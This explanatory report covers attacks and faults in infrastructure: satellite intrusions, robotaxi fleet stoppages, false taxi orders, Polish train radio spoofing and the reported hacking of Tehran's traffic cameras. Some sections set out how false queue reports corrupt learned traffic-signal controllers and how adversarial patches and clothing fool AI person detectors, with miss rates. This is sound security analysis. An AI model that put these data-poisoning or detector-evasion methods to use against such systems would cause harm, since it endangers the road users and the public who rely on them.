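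When a ground antenna breaks, engineers find the damaged part, replace it and test the link. A faulty software update is closer to the KA-SAT attack because it can disable thousands of modems at once. To fix it, the operator stops sending out the update, restores the previous version where possible and replaces the modems that no longer respond. Viasat used the last two remedies after the attack, restoring some modems over the air and shipping nearly 30,000 replacements by the end of March 2022. That would be about a three-year supply of spares for the example network above, where 10,000 modems break down each year.

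After an intrusion, the operator has to cut off the intruders' access before repairing the modems, because intruders who can still send commands can disable each modem again after the repair. The operator may also have to do the repairs through the management network that the intruders were using.

Partial success is worth much less, too. Suppose an operator has 50 accounts and servers to clean, and each cleaning works with a probability of 99%. If these were 50 broken parts, about 49 or 50 would work again and service would be almost back to normal. But one remaining foothold may be enough for an intruder. The chance of removing all of them is

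0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61,

which leaves a 39% chance that the intruder can return.

| | Antenna fault | Faulty update | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing equipment | Fixes it | Fixes it if the new equipment has working software | Fixes it only if the intruder is gone |
| Restoring older software | Does not help | Usually fixes it | May restore the intruder's access as well |
| Repairing through the management network | Safe | Safe | Unsafe until the operator has secured the network |
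| Knowing when the repair is complete | The link passes its tests | The modems stay online | No single test can confirm it |

Viasat responded by moving the service to new infrastructure, which took about six months. Colaluca said the company was still under attack in 2023 and fully expected the same intruders to come back.

After a break-in, a satellite operator can rebuild its control centre but cannot replace a computer in orbit. ESA could undo all of the Thales team's changes to OPS-SAT by resetting the satellite's working memory, because it knew the team had kept the whole experiment there. After a real break-in, the operator would not know which memory the attacker had changed, so it would need to restart the satellite from something like the golden image described in the previous section.

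The operator first has to recognize the intrusion. Liu and Sun point out that a skilled attacker could imitate the rate at which radiation flips bits in memory, or act during a solar storm or scheduled maintenance. An operator who blamed radiation would reset the satellite and leave the intruder's access to the ground network in place.

Decades after a satellite is damaged, investigators may still not know whether the cause was an attack or a malfunction. In 1998 the German-American satellite ROSAT turned its X-ray sensor towards the Sun, which permanently damaged the sensor. Ear (2025), in *Towards Principled Analysis and Mitigation of Space Cyber Risks*, includes ROSAT among 108 attacks on space systems and links it to a confirmed break-in at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, but accepts that the cause is debatable. A malfunction remains possible, and too little information survives to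 reconstruct the supposed attack. Ear divided it into five steps, each with two to six plausible techniques, which gives 2 × 3 × 4 × 6 × 3 = 432 possible versions.

A break-in can continue to cause damage after the intruder is gone if an AI system used data from the satellite during the intrusion. A break-in like the one on OPS-SAT may leave false images in the archive that look genuine, which are harder to find than the gap left by an outage like the one on KA-SAT. The operator would have to work out when the intrusion began, set aside the images taken since then, and retrain any model trained on them.

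## Attacks on robotaxi fleets, trains and traffic signals

Like a satellite, a driverless taxi depends on a control centre and a network. A laser aimed at a LiDAR sensor falsifies the readings of one car at a time, but a fault or break-in at the control centre can affect the whole fleet. By early December 2026, no operator or authority had publicly confirmed a break-in to a driverless fleet's control systems. However, fleets have stopped for other reasons, and those stoppages are the best available evidence of what an intruder could do.

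### What the cars share

An operator's robotaxis share the same driving software, maps and dispatch system, which assigns cars to passengers. If a car's software cannot determine what to do, it can send a question to a person at a remote-assistance centre. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that operators worldwide use such help to varying degrees.

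Cars that run the same software share its mistakes. Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that a June 2026 recall covered nearly 4,000 Waymo robotaxis because they might drive past ramp closures into construction sites. For human drivers to pose the same risk, nearly 4,000 people would need to have the same blind spot. Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that construction zones were still a problem in November, when California regulators intervened and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

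### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes.

The cars' software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes waits for remote assistance to confirm that it can go.

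Waymo's (2026) filing to a state regulator describes how this went wrong. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and the cars had little trouble for some hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began calling cars back to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above their usual level, and answers slowed down. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

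A small increase in questions can cause a long wait. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 assistants each need 30 seconds per question, so together they answer 40 a minute. If 30 questions arrive each minute, cars seldom wait long. If 50 arrive, the backlog grows by

50 − 40 = 10 questions a minute.

After 55 minutes, 550 questions are waiting, and a new one takes about 550/40 ≈ 14 minutes to reach an assistant. In practice the backlog would level off sooner, because a waiting car sends no further questions. A small staff is normally enough because cars get stuck at different times and for different reasons. The power cut was a common-cause failure because it led many cars to send the same question at once.

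Waymo counted 829 of its vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help, an average of just under two per car. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, staff or first responders had to retrieve it. The company points out that some stops had other causes, such as congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have confused stops with vehicles.

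The 96% figure does not show how long the stops lasted, and Waymo has kept the detailed records confidential. The city's evidence comes from emergency calls and staff reports. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed also on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments, lists 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before. One stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Others obstructed crews going to two fires, including the substation fire, and seven incidents involved blocked public transport vehicles.

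Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The hotline had also failed during an emergency in June 2025, when five calls got no effective response and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. Most of the incident reports in December came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, because suspending new rides does not clear cars already stuck in the street. SFMTA cautions that its records probably miss many incidents and cannot fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

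The driving AI handled most of the dark signals, but the people responding to its requests were the bottleneck. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous-vehicle safety, told Fortune that the problem was an "operational management failure".

Waymo has since added an alert for surges in remote-assistance requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. These changes should help in the next power cut, but they would do less against an intruder who shut down remote assistance, because requests about police officers, road works and blocked lanes would also go unanswered. The blackout marker also needs protection, because an intruder who set it falsely could give every car in the region the same wrong information.

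### A larger simultaneous stoppage in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm (Caixin Global, *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to get out into heavy traffic. Other vehicles rear-ended some of the stationary cars, though police reported no injuries.

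San Francisco had more stops, but they were spread over 11 hours, and in most cases the car then drove on. In Wuhan the cars stopped together, some passengers waited nearly two hours, and the service closed for about four months. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) found in early September that the service had partly returned, mostly in the suburbs, and that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause.

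Police suspected a system failure. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a broken link between the cars and the company's central computers was more likely than a fault in the driving software. One passenger heard an automated message that blamed a "network issue". *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a column on a Chinese news site, states as fact that losing the link triggered a programmed safety stop, but cites no official finding.

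If Zhu is right, an attacker could stop a fleet of this kind by cutting its link, without deceiving any sensors or altering any models. The AI models that break into company networks could make the central computers easier to reach. But nothing published so far suggests that anyone attacked Apollo Go.

The authorities treated the stoppage as an industry-wide problem. Reuters' *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) relayed a report that China had stopped issuing new permits to all operators, but Reuters could not verify it. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reports that the country was authorizing robotaxis again by late July.

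Smaller stoppages have continued in San Francisco. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). In November, several cars stopped at flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams, so Waymo paused its service in the city, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

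### False taxi orders and false stop signals

Attackers have caused similar disruption with human-driven taxis. On 1 September 2022, somebody used bulk orders in the Yandex Taxi app to send several dozen drivers to Moscow's Fili district, causing a traffic jam. Newsweek reported that Yandex had confirmed the attack and fixed the weakness, and that nobody had yet claimed responsibility.

The attackers did not need to touch a vehicle, since drivers go where the dispatch system sends them. A driver who arrives to find a queue of other taxis and no passenger can work out what has happened and leave, but a driverless car would follow its order until the dispatch system cancelled it.

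Dispatch can also fail this way without a break-in. In October 2025 Riley Walz, a San Francisco programmer, described a prank in which about 50 people ordered Waymo cars to the same dead-end street at once. Every order was genuine, so checking customers' identities would not have stopped it. Limiting how many cars may head for one street would help against both pranks and false orders. It would also help when a concert ends and thousands of people want a ride, although it would leave some of them waiting.

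The attack on Polish trains exploited an even simpler weakness. Many Polish trains carried radios that applied the brakes when they received a fixed sequence of tones, so that anyone who saw danger on the line could stop all trains nearby. The radios did not check who sent the tones. On 25 and 26 August 2023, unauthorised signals stopped more than 20 trains, according to *The Cheap Radio Hack That Disrupted Poland's Railway System* (Greenberg, 2023). The senders also broadcast the Russian national anthem, but this is weak evidence of who was responsible, because police in Białystok later arrested two Polish citizens over stops in that area.

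The designers had a reason to leave out authentication, since a false stop causes a delay, while a genuine warning that fails because of a wrong key could lead to deaths. That choice made sense when false stops were rare and came only from mistakes, but an attacker can repeat them every night. Poland planned to replace the old radios with digital ones that authenticate the sender.

| Event | Cause | Part played by AI |
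|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2025 | Power cut | Driving AI handled most dark signals; human assistants could not keep up |
| Wuhan, 2026 | Undisclosed; police suspected a system failure | AI drove the cars, but no evidence shows that it failed |
| Moscow, 2022 | Attack on a taxi service's ordering system | None known; people drove the taxis |
| Poland, 2023 | Attack with false radio signals | None |

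### Traffic signals that learn

Some researchers want AI to control the junctions as well as the cars. Their usual method is reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error, normally in a simulator. At each step the controller receives the state s (the reported queues) and chooses an action a (which road gets a green light). It then receives a reward r, such as minus the number of waiting cars. It stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from each choice, and corrects the estimate after every step:

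new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here s′ is the next state, and "max" means the highest estimate among the actions a′ available there. α is the learning rate, and γ, which is less than 1, gives later rewards less weight. Suppose the old estimate is −40, six cars are waiting, the best estimate for the next state is −30, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The bracketed term is then −6 − 27 + 40 = 7, and the new estimate is −39.3. After many repetitions, the controller chooses the action with the highest estimate.

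The queue data may come from detectors in the road or from radio messages sent by the cars. The formula includes no check that a reported car exists. False reports during training also corrupt the reward, so the harm continues after the reports stop.

In a simple example, two equally busy roads, A and B, meet at a junction. Every 10 seconds the controller gives one road a green light, up to five cars leave that road, and then two new cars arrive on each road. A controller trained here would learn approximately to give the green light to the longer queue. We assume that road A gets the green light when the queues are equal.

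When the reports are accurate, the lights alternate and the queues swing between two and four cars. If an attacker adds ten phantom cars to every report from road B, road A gets a green light only when its real queue is at least ten cars longer than B's, so B's light is often green when hardly any cars are there. The table gives the average queues and waits once the pattern settles. Each wait is the average queue divided by the arrival rate of 0.2 cars a second.

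| | Queue on A | Queue on B | Wait on A | Wait on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reports | 3 cars | 3 cars | 15 s | 15 s |
| Ten phantom cars on B | 11 cars | 2.8 cars | 55 s | 14 s |

The average wait across both roads rises from 15 to 34.5 seconds. The damage is limited, though, because road A's queue eventually grows longer than the phantom queue. A broken detector that always counted ten cars too many would cause the same harm.

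An attacker can watch the junction and keep B's reported queue slightly longer than A's. Road A then never gets a green light, and its queue grows by 12 cars a minute for as long as the attack lasts. A rule that gives every road at least one turn in six would slow the growth to seven cars a minute. Alternating the lights would clear both roads, since five cars could leave each road every 20 seconds and only four would arrive. Fixed timing is a good fallback here against both broken detectors and false reports, though it wastes green time when one road is much busier than the other.

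The best-known measurement of such an attack concerns a controller that does not learn. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, studied I-SIG, a US system that plans signal timings from the positions and speeds that cars report. In their simulation of an intersection, a single vehicle sending false data increased the total delay by as much as 68.1%. Without an attack, I-SIG had reduced delay by 26.6% compared with ordinary signals. Multiplying the two effects gives

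0.734 × 1.681 ≈ 1.234,

so the attacked system was about 23% worse than having no such system at all.

One vehicle could do this partly because I-SIG's designers planned for a period when only some cars send reports. If a car reports that it has stopped far back from the junction, the software infers that cars that don't send reports fill the space in front of it. This is a sensible guess when the report is true, but it also lets one false report add a whole queue of nonexistent cars.

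In *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, Qu, Tang and Ma (2021) simulated groups of vehicles that learned to shorten their own journeys by sending false reports to learned signal controllers. The benefit shrank as more vehicles joined in, because there were fewer honest drivers to take green time from. The vehicles were trained to save time rather than to block the city, so the study shows that false reports can manipulate a learned controller but does not show how large a jam they could cause.

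### The air-traffic fault of November 2026

In the first hours of a large outage, operators often cannot tell whether the cause is a fault or an attack. In mid-November 2026, a network fault at the US Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency had outages in the same week. On 17 November, Fortune ran a headline claiming that the White House was starting to admit that airline tickets were "under attack from rogue AI". But the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them.

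The symptoms alone seldom settle the matter. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack after seeing some evidence are

odds before × (chance of the evidence in an attack / chance of it in an accident).

A network outage looks much the same whether an attack or an accident caused it, so the outage alone barely changes the odds of an attack. Suppose 5% of such outages are attacks, and investigators find no suspicious logins in 95% of accidents but only 20% of attacks. Finding none would then lower the probability of an attack from 5% to about 1%. Login records take time to get, though, and a skilled intruder may have altered them.

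Some outages also fall between the two categories. Organizations are hurrying to patch weaknesses that AI has found, and hurried patches can break systems. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching. By that account, nobody attacked the agency, but the outage would not have happened without the threat of attack.

The grounding was a sensible precaution before anyone knew the cause, because aircraft on the ground are safe from both a network fault and an intruder. But it also cost airlines and passengers a great deal, which an attacker might want.

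### When stopping is what the attacker wants

Engineers design self-driving cars to reach a safe state when something goes wrong, and the simplest way to do that is to stop. Stopping is usually right for a single car with a failed sensor. The car may block a lane, but traffic can go around it and a crew can collect it.

The same rule works badly when a hundred cars follow it at once. If a crew needs half an hour to reach and move one car, ten crews need five hours to clear a hundred, and the stopped cars may block the crews' route. A safety case that covers vehicles only one at a time will not show this problem, because each car has done what its designers intended.

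Protesters in San Francisco immobilized individual robotaxis in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. This took one person per car, so it could annoy an operator but not paralyse a fleet. An operator may also stop its service in response to violence, as Waymo did in downtown Los Angeles after demonstrators burned at least six of its cars in June 2025. The company paused service there again during later protests, according to Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*. An intruder with access to the control centre could stop a fleet without physically attacking the cars.

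Stopping in better places would reduce the harm, and Zhu argues that the cars in Wuhan should have pulled over to the roadside. A draft compulsory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, goes further. According to 凤凰网科技, it requires a car to handle the situation with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. Attackers have little reason to cut a car's link if the car can finish its trip or find a parking place on its own.

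If an intruder has altered the driving software, the operator would want every robotaxi to stop at once, but a car built to drive without contact might keep going. One answer is to have a small, separate computer on each car that accepts an authenticated stop order. If the car just loses contact, it only pulls over. The key for the stop order then becomes valuable, because anyone who steals it can stop the fleet.

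An operator can also limit how many cars one order reaches by splitting the fleet among separately managed systems. If ten systems each run 100 of a fleet's 1,000 cars, an intruder in one of them can stop only 100 cars. Similarly, Viasat's separately managed customers kept their service when the rest of KA-SAT's network failed. However, a fleet operator that splits its cars this way has to pay for and guard ten systems, and in a real emergency it has to send the stop order ten times.

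## The hacked traffic cameras of Tehran

An intruder can also leave a system running normally and copy what it records. Israel reportedly did this for years with Tehran's traffic cameras before an air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026. The intruder targeted the cameras and their network, using AI as a tool. Nobody has reported that Israel deceived a model or altered a picture.

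### Who said what

The Financial Times published the first detailed account, which also appeared in The Irish Times as *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026). Two unnamed people said that for years Israel had access to nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras and sent the images, encrypted, to servers in Tel Aviv and southern Israel. One of them said a particular camera showed where senior officials' bodyguards parked their own cars.

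Three weeks later the Associated Press published a similar account, including the parked cars, in *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent* (Kang and Mednick, 2026). It relied on an unnamed intelligence official and an unnamed person briefed on the operation. Since neither news organization named its sources, readers cannot tell whether the second account confirms the first or comes from the same people.

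Other unnamed officials support the main claim. One senior Israeli officer said, "Everything that can be breached we tried to breach", and listed traffic cameras among the targets, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026). These officials' accounts agree on the break-in, but they may want Israel's spies to look formidable, and much less has been said on the record.

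| Speaker | Statement | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Dan Caine, chair of the US joint chiefs of staff | Israel struck after a "trigger event", with help from US intelligence | Does not mention cameras |
| Mahmoud Nabavian, Iranian member of parliament | Israel controls "all the cameras at our intersections" | Dates from September 2025, before the strike |
| Alexander Bortnikov, head of Russia's FSB security service | "Backdoors" in Tehran's video systems helped locate the victims | Comes from a country that did not carry out the strike |

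The CIA declined to comment to the Financial Times, and the Israeli prime minister's office did not respond to the Associated Press. No public account explains how the intruders got in, which AI models they used or how much the cameras contributed.

The accounts differ on the timing. The Associated Press's source said that Israel brought the operation forward after learning of a meeting at Khamenei's compound. *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* (Berman, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the United States and Israel delayed it from Friday night to Saturday morning. In both accounts, news of the meeting determined when the attack began.

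### From footage to a pattern of life

To follow people through years of video, software first turns the pictures into records. Each record gives a place, a time and something that identifies the vehicle or person, such as a number plate. For a face, a neural network calculates a list of numbers that comes out similar for different pictures of the same person. The software treats two faces as a match if the distance between their lists, f₁ and f₂, is small enough:

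|f₁ − f₂| < threshold.

Linking the matching records shows when someone arrives at work, which route they take and whom they meet. The Financial Times reported that Israel's algorithms helped compile the guards' addresses, working hours and routes, and the names of the officials they usually protected. Intelligence officers call such a profile a "pattern of life".

A guard's parked car can be useful evidence that a leader is holding a meeting. In an invented example, the leader holds a meeting on one working day in five, and the guard's car is outside on 90% of meeting days and 10% of other days. Before anyone checks for the car, the odds of a meeting are 1 to 4. Seeing the car multiplies them by 0.9/0.1 = 9, giving 9 to 4, or a probability of about 69%.

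If four guards' cars followed the same pattern independently, seeing all four would raise the odds to

9⁴ / 4 ≈ 1,640 to 1.

But guards share a duty roster, so all four cars could arrive at an empty building for a training day. An analyst who treated the cars as independent evidence would make the same mistake as an engineer who multiplied the failure rates of two sensors connected to the same blocked tap.

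Newer models also let an analyst search video by describing an event in words. The Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026), another Financial Times investigation, describes searches for events such as two men handing over a bag or a car repeatedly passing the same spot. Older tools offered a few dozen preset searches. A co-founder of Airis, a company that sells such tools, says work that took days now takes minutes. Iran also hacked cameras in Israel, but reportedly got less from them because it could not process the continuous stream of images.

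Israel's many other sources included mobile phone networks, the databases of Iran's security forces, and the central hubs through which Iran had routed its internet traffic so that it could cut citizens off. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Israeli intelligence had monitored the almost weekly meetings of Khamenei and his closest advisers for much of the previous year. The Financial Times's sources said the CIA had a human source, whose information they considered more concrete than the intercepted data. Israel also disrupted about a dozen phone towers near the compound, so that anyone trying to warn the guards would hear a busy signal.

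A source quoted by ABC15, a US television station, called the system an AI-powered "target production machine" but said a team of people had to validate its recommendations. Israeli military doctrine also requires two senior officers to independently confirm a target's location.

The evidence therefore does not establish that AI found Khamenei. He was also above ground, and one of the Financial Times's sources said that Israel's bombs could not have reached him in either of his bunkers.

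### What a modern camera gives away

Many cameras now analyse their own video, so an intruder may not need to. Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* explains that specialized chips let cameras do analysis that was once done in data centres. Some cameras send digital descriptions of faces along with the pictures, so a computer can identify people even when the image is grainy. Iran uses face recognition on subway cameras to find women who do not wear the compulsory headscarf. An intruder in such a system might be able to copy its matches as well as its video, although no source says that Israel did so.

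In the United States, the security researcher Matt Brown bought a used Motorola license plate reader and found that anyone on its network could watch the video and read the vehicle data without logging in. He then found more than 150 plate readers streaming openly to the internet. 404 Media's *Researcher Turns Insecure License Plate Cameras Into Open Source Surveillance Tool* puts the total at about 170, including those other people found.

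Will Freeman, a privacy campaigner, wrote a program that turned the streams into a spreadsheet. For a plate reader near Chicago, it listed each passing car's plate, make, model and colour, with the time. Freeman said that ten plate readers in well-chosen places would be enough to track people's regular movements around a city. Motorola replied that it had stopped selling the model in 2022 and that some customers had exposed the devices by changing their network settings. It said it was helping them correct the settings and preparing a software update.

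The analysis is also much smaller than the video. A typical video stream of 2 million bits per second produces 21.6 gigabytes a day. If 10,000 cars pass in a day and each record takes 100 bytes, the plate data totals one megabyte, about 20,000 times less. An intruder could copy a year of plate data in the time it takes to copy about 25 minutes of video.

Criminals have used a city's cameras to track people with no reported help from AI. In 2018 a hacker working for the Sinaloa drug cartel used Mexico City's camera system to follow an FBI official and identify people the official met, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025), as quoted by CyberScoop. The hacker also had the official's call records and phone locations. The information helped the cartel track and kill informants, according to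 The Star's *Sinaloa cartel used phone data and surveillance cameras to find FBI informants* (2025).

Russian military intelligence has targeted cameras on a larger scale. The Czech cyber agency NÚKIB reports that a Russian unit targeted more than 10,000 cameras, 81% of them in Ukraine, and collected still images and metadata. Some of the cameras were at border crossings and railway hubs, where they could show aid shipments. The unit may have gained access to fewer cameras than it targeted.

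### One camera, two users

A broken camera goes dark, somebody notices, and a technician repairs it. Operators measure how well this works by availability, the share of time the equipment is usable:

availability = working time / (working time + repair time).

A camera that runs for 1,000 days between faults and takes three days to repair has an availability of 99.7%. This figure does not change if an intruder copies the camera's pictures. An accuracy test would not reveal the intrusion either, because the camera still reads plates correctly. Good maintenance also helps the intruder, since a dirty lens or a power cut disrupts the pictures for both the intruder and the operator.

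A poultry farmer in northern Israel discovered that a camera had been hacked only because its language setting had changed to Arabic. The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use cameras to track troops, military targets in Israel, Ukraine* reports that the camera, which overlooked a chicken coop, also showed Israeli security activity near the Lebanese border. Hackers got into more than 250 cameras in Israel between April 2025 and April 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Выявлен взлом сотен камер наблюдения возле стратегических объектов* (2026), but this count can include only the intrusions that somebody noticed.

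Tehran had been warned that its cameras were insecure. An exile group leaked footage from Evin prison in 2021, and another group claimed in 2022 to have hacked more than 5,000 cameras around the city. Yet the authorities installed more cameras during protests in December 2025, and a regional official told the Financial Times that Israel watched those streams too. Switching the cameras off would have immediately deprived the police of a useful tool, and the harm from the leak was not visible until the strike.

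The accident most similar to this kind of theft is a wrong setting, such as those that exposed the American plate readers. It leaks the same data, and the camera keeps working in both cases. An operator can find the mistake by checking which devices respond to connections from outside the network, but that check would miss an intruder who is already inside and sends data out through a hidden connection.

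Fixing a hacked camera system also achieves less than fixing a broken one. It protects only future recordings, because the operator cannot get back what the intruder has copied. Those copies can remain useful to the intruder, since a driver can get a new number plate but cannot easily change their face or home address.

### Keeping an intruder out, or leaving little to take

Many operators put cameras on a separate network with no connection to the internet. This would have prevented the open streaming Brown found, and it stops the many attackers who only look for easy targets. After Khamenei's death, Russia shut down parts of the camera system that protects Vladimir Putin while engineers tried to seal it off from the internet, according to the Financial Times.

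Keeping cameras on a private network can make operators careless about security inside it. Brown suspects that Tehran's cameras were on such a network and says that these systems often require no passwords, because their designers assume that no intruder will get in. But an insider can let an intruder in, and a spy agency can tamper with equipment before delivery. India set a deadline of 1 April 2026 for a ban on Chinese cameras. The ban addresses the risk of a hostile manufacturer, but not the risk of weak passwords on cameras made elsewhere.

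Authentication between devices addresses this weakness. If each camera sends its data only to a server that proves its identity with a secret key, an intruder on the network cannot get the video just by requesting it. They have to steal a key or break into the server, which receives the data from every camera. Authentication therefore protects the individual cameras better than the central server.

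Keeping less data limits the damage if these barriers fail. An intruder can take everything in storage on the day of the break-in and everything the cameras record until the intruder loses access. If the operator keeps records for R days and the intruder has access for T days, the intruder can take R + T days of data.

| | Intruder stays 2 days | Intruder stays 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Operator keeps records for a year | 367 days | 1,460 days |
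| Operator keeps records for a week | 9 days | 1,102 days |

Deleting records after a week cuts the loss from a brief break-in by almost 98%, but it cuts the loss from a three-year intrusion by only about a quarter. If Israel really copied Tehran's footage for years, a short retention period would have made little difference.

Outgoing traffic is a good place to look for a long intrusion, because encryption hides the contents of stolen data but not its destination or volume. Video from 1,000 cameras at the rate above would add 2 billion bits per second, which a network operator should notice. The plate records from the same cameras would add only about 90,000 bits per second and could easily pass as routine traffic.

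A list of approved destinations works better than an alarm that detects large volumes of outgoing data. A traffic camera needs to contact very few computers, so the network can block connections to all others, whether an intruder or a wrong setting causes them. But an intruder can still send data through an approved computer, such as one that distributes updates.

Pointing a camera elsewhere is sometimes the best protection. Israel's cyber agency helped the poultry farmer secure the camera and also turned it away from the military activity, so anyone who gets into it next won't see that activity.

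### Public safety and the stored record

The case for central analysis is that evidence of one crime may be spread across many cameras. Police tracing a stolen car or a missing child can follow one vehicle through a whole city if a single system holds all the sightings. A European official whose country uses language-based search in its cities told the Financial Times that the search can look for "behaviour, not objects". Police also cannot know in advance which car will matter to a case. In *Automated License Plate Readers*, the EFF, a civil liberties group that criticizes the practice, describes patrol cars driving up and down every block to collect plates in the hope of solving future cases.

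The people who argue for these benefits are largely those who sell or use the tools, and they mostly cite what the tools can do. Figures for how many cases the stored records solve would strengthen their arguments.

A central system may also be easier to protect. Scattered cameras often belong to people who never change the password, and a scan in 2026 found nearly three million unprotected feeds worldwide. Suppose 1,000 separately run cameras each have a 5% chance of a break-in during a year, while a professionally run central system with the same number of cameras has a 1% chance of a break-in that exposes them all. On average, intruders would get into 50 cameras a year if they were run separately and 10 if they were run centrally.

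The average hides the danger of losing all the cameras together. To follow a car past ten particular cameras, an intruder needs all ten. If the separate break-ins are independent, the chance is

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 trillion,

against 1 in 100 for the central system. The central database is a common cause of failure for privacy. Separate cameras lose much of their advantage if they share a flaw, as millions of cameras sold under dozens of brand names did in 2019.

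The stored record can also be dangerous when its owner uses it, and security against intruders does not prevent that harm. Recorded Future judges in *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) that AI-driven surveillance likely helped the Iranian government violently suppress protests in January 2026.

One compromise is for each camera to compare passing plates with a list of wanted vehicles and immediately delete any that don't match. Police could still find a stolen car the next time it passed, and an intruder would find no history of other cars' movements. But detectives could not look up where a car had been before they suspected its driver. The list would also need protection, since criminals could use it to learn which cars the police were looking for.

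## Hiding people and vehicles from automated surveillance

Some people try to keep surveillance software from detecting them or their cars by using printed patterns on their clothes or vehicles. This requires no access to the cameras or the network. Such patterns have worked well against research models, but there is much less evidence about commercial systems, and a person who goes undetected in one video frame may be detected in the next.

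### From a picture to an alert

Automated surveillance usually has four steps. Detection finds the people and vehicles in each frame. Tracking follows each one from frame to frame. Identification compares a face or number plate with stored records. The last step, the alert, might notify a guard when somebody enters a closed area at night.

If the detector misses a person, the system cannot track or identify them. An attack on the tracker can split one person's path in two or assign it to someone else. Defeating identification leaves the person visible but anonymous, or misidentified as someone else. An attacker can also flood the system with false detections and distract its operators, as *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) describes.

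A pattern that works at one step of automated surveillance may fail at another. According to *PapMOT* (2025), an ordinary adversarial patch created extra, false identities in a tracker but did not change the identity assigned to the wearer. Changing that identity required a patch designed for the purpose.

### Patches and clothing that hide a person

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes the best-known early example, a patch about 40 cm square that a person holds in front of their body. Thys and his colleagues searched for a pattern that would lower the scores of YOLOv2, a popular detector at the time. When they added the patch to photographs digitally, the detector found only 26% of the people it had found before, compared with 87% for a patch of random noise. Another of their patches came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector's score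 for teddy bears seemed to overpower its score for people.

The team also filmed people with a printed patch and thought it worked quite well, but gave no success rate. The patch had to be in the right position, and the team's patches worked poorly against detectors with a very different design.

*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of clothing patterned on all sides against ordinary cameras and thermal cameras, which form a picture from heat. The cameras filmed five volunteers in groups of two to four, from every side and at distances of 2 to 15 metres. Filming took place indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall. The table gives the share of people each detector missed.

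| Detector | Ordinary clothes | Random pattern | Designed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combines both images at the start | 15.2% | 15.6% | 73.5% |
| Combines them midway | 19.6% | 21.5% | 76.5% |
| Combines its findings at the end | 15.3% | 15.3% | 79.2% |
| Visible light only | 9.4% | 8.8% | 61.2% |
| Thermal only | 11.6% | 9.7% | 64.4% |

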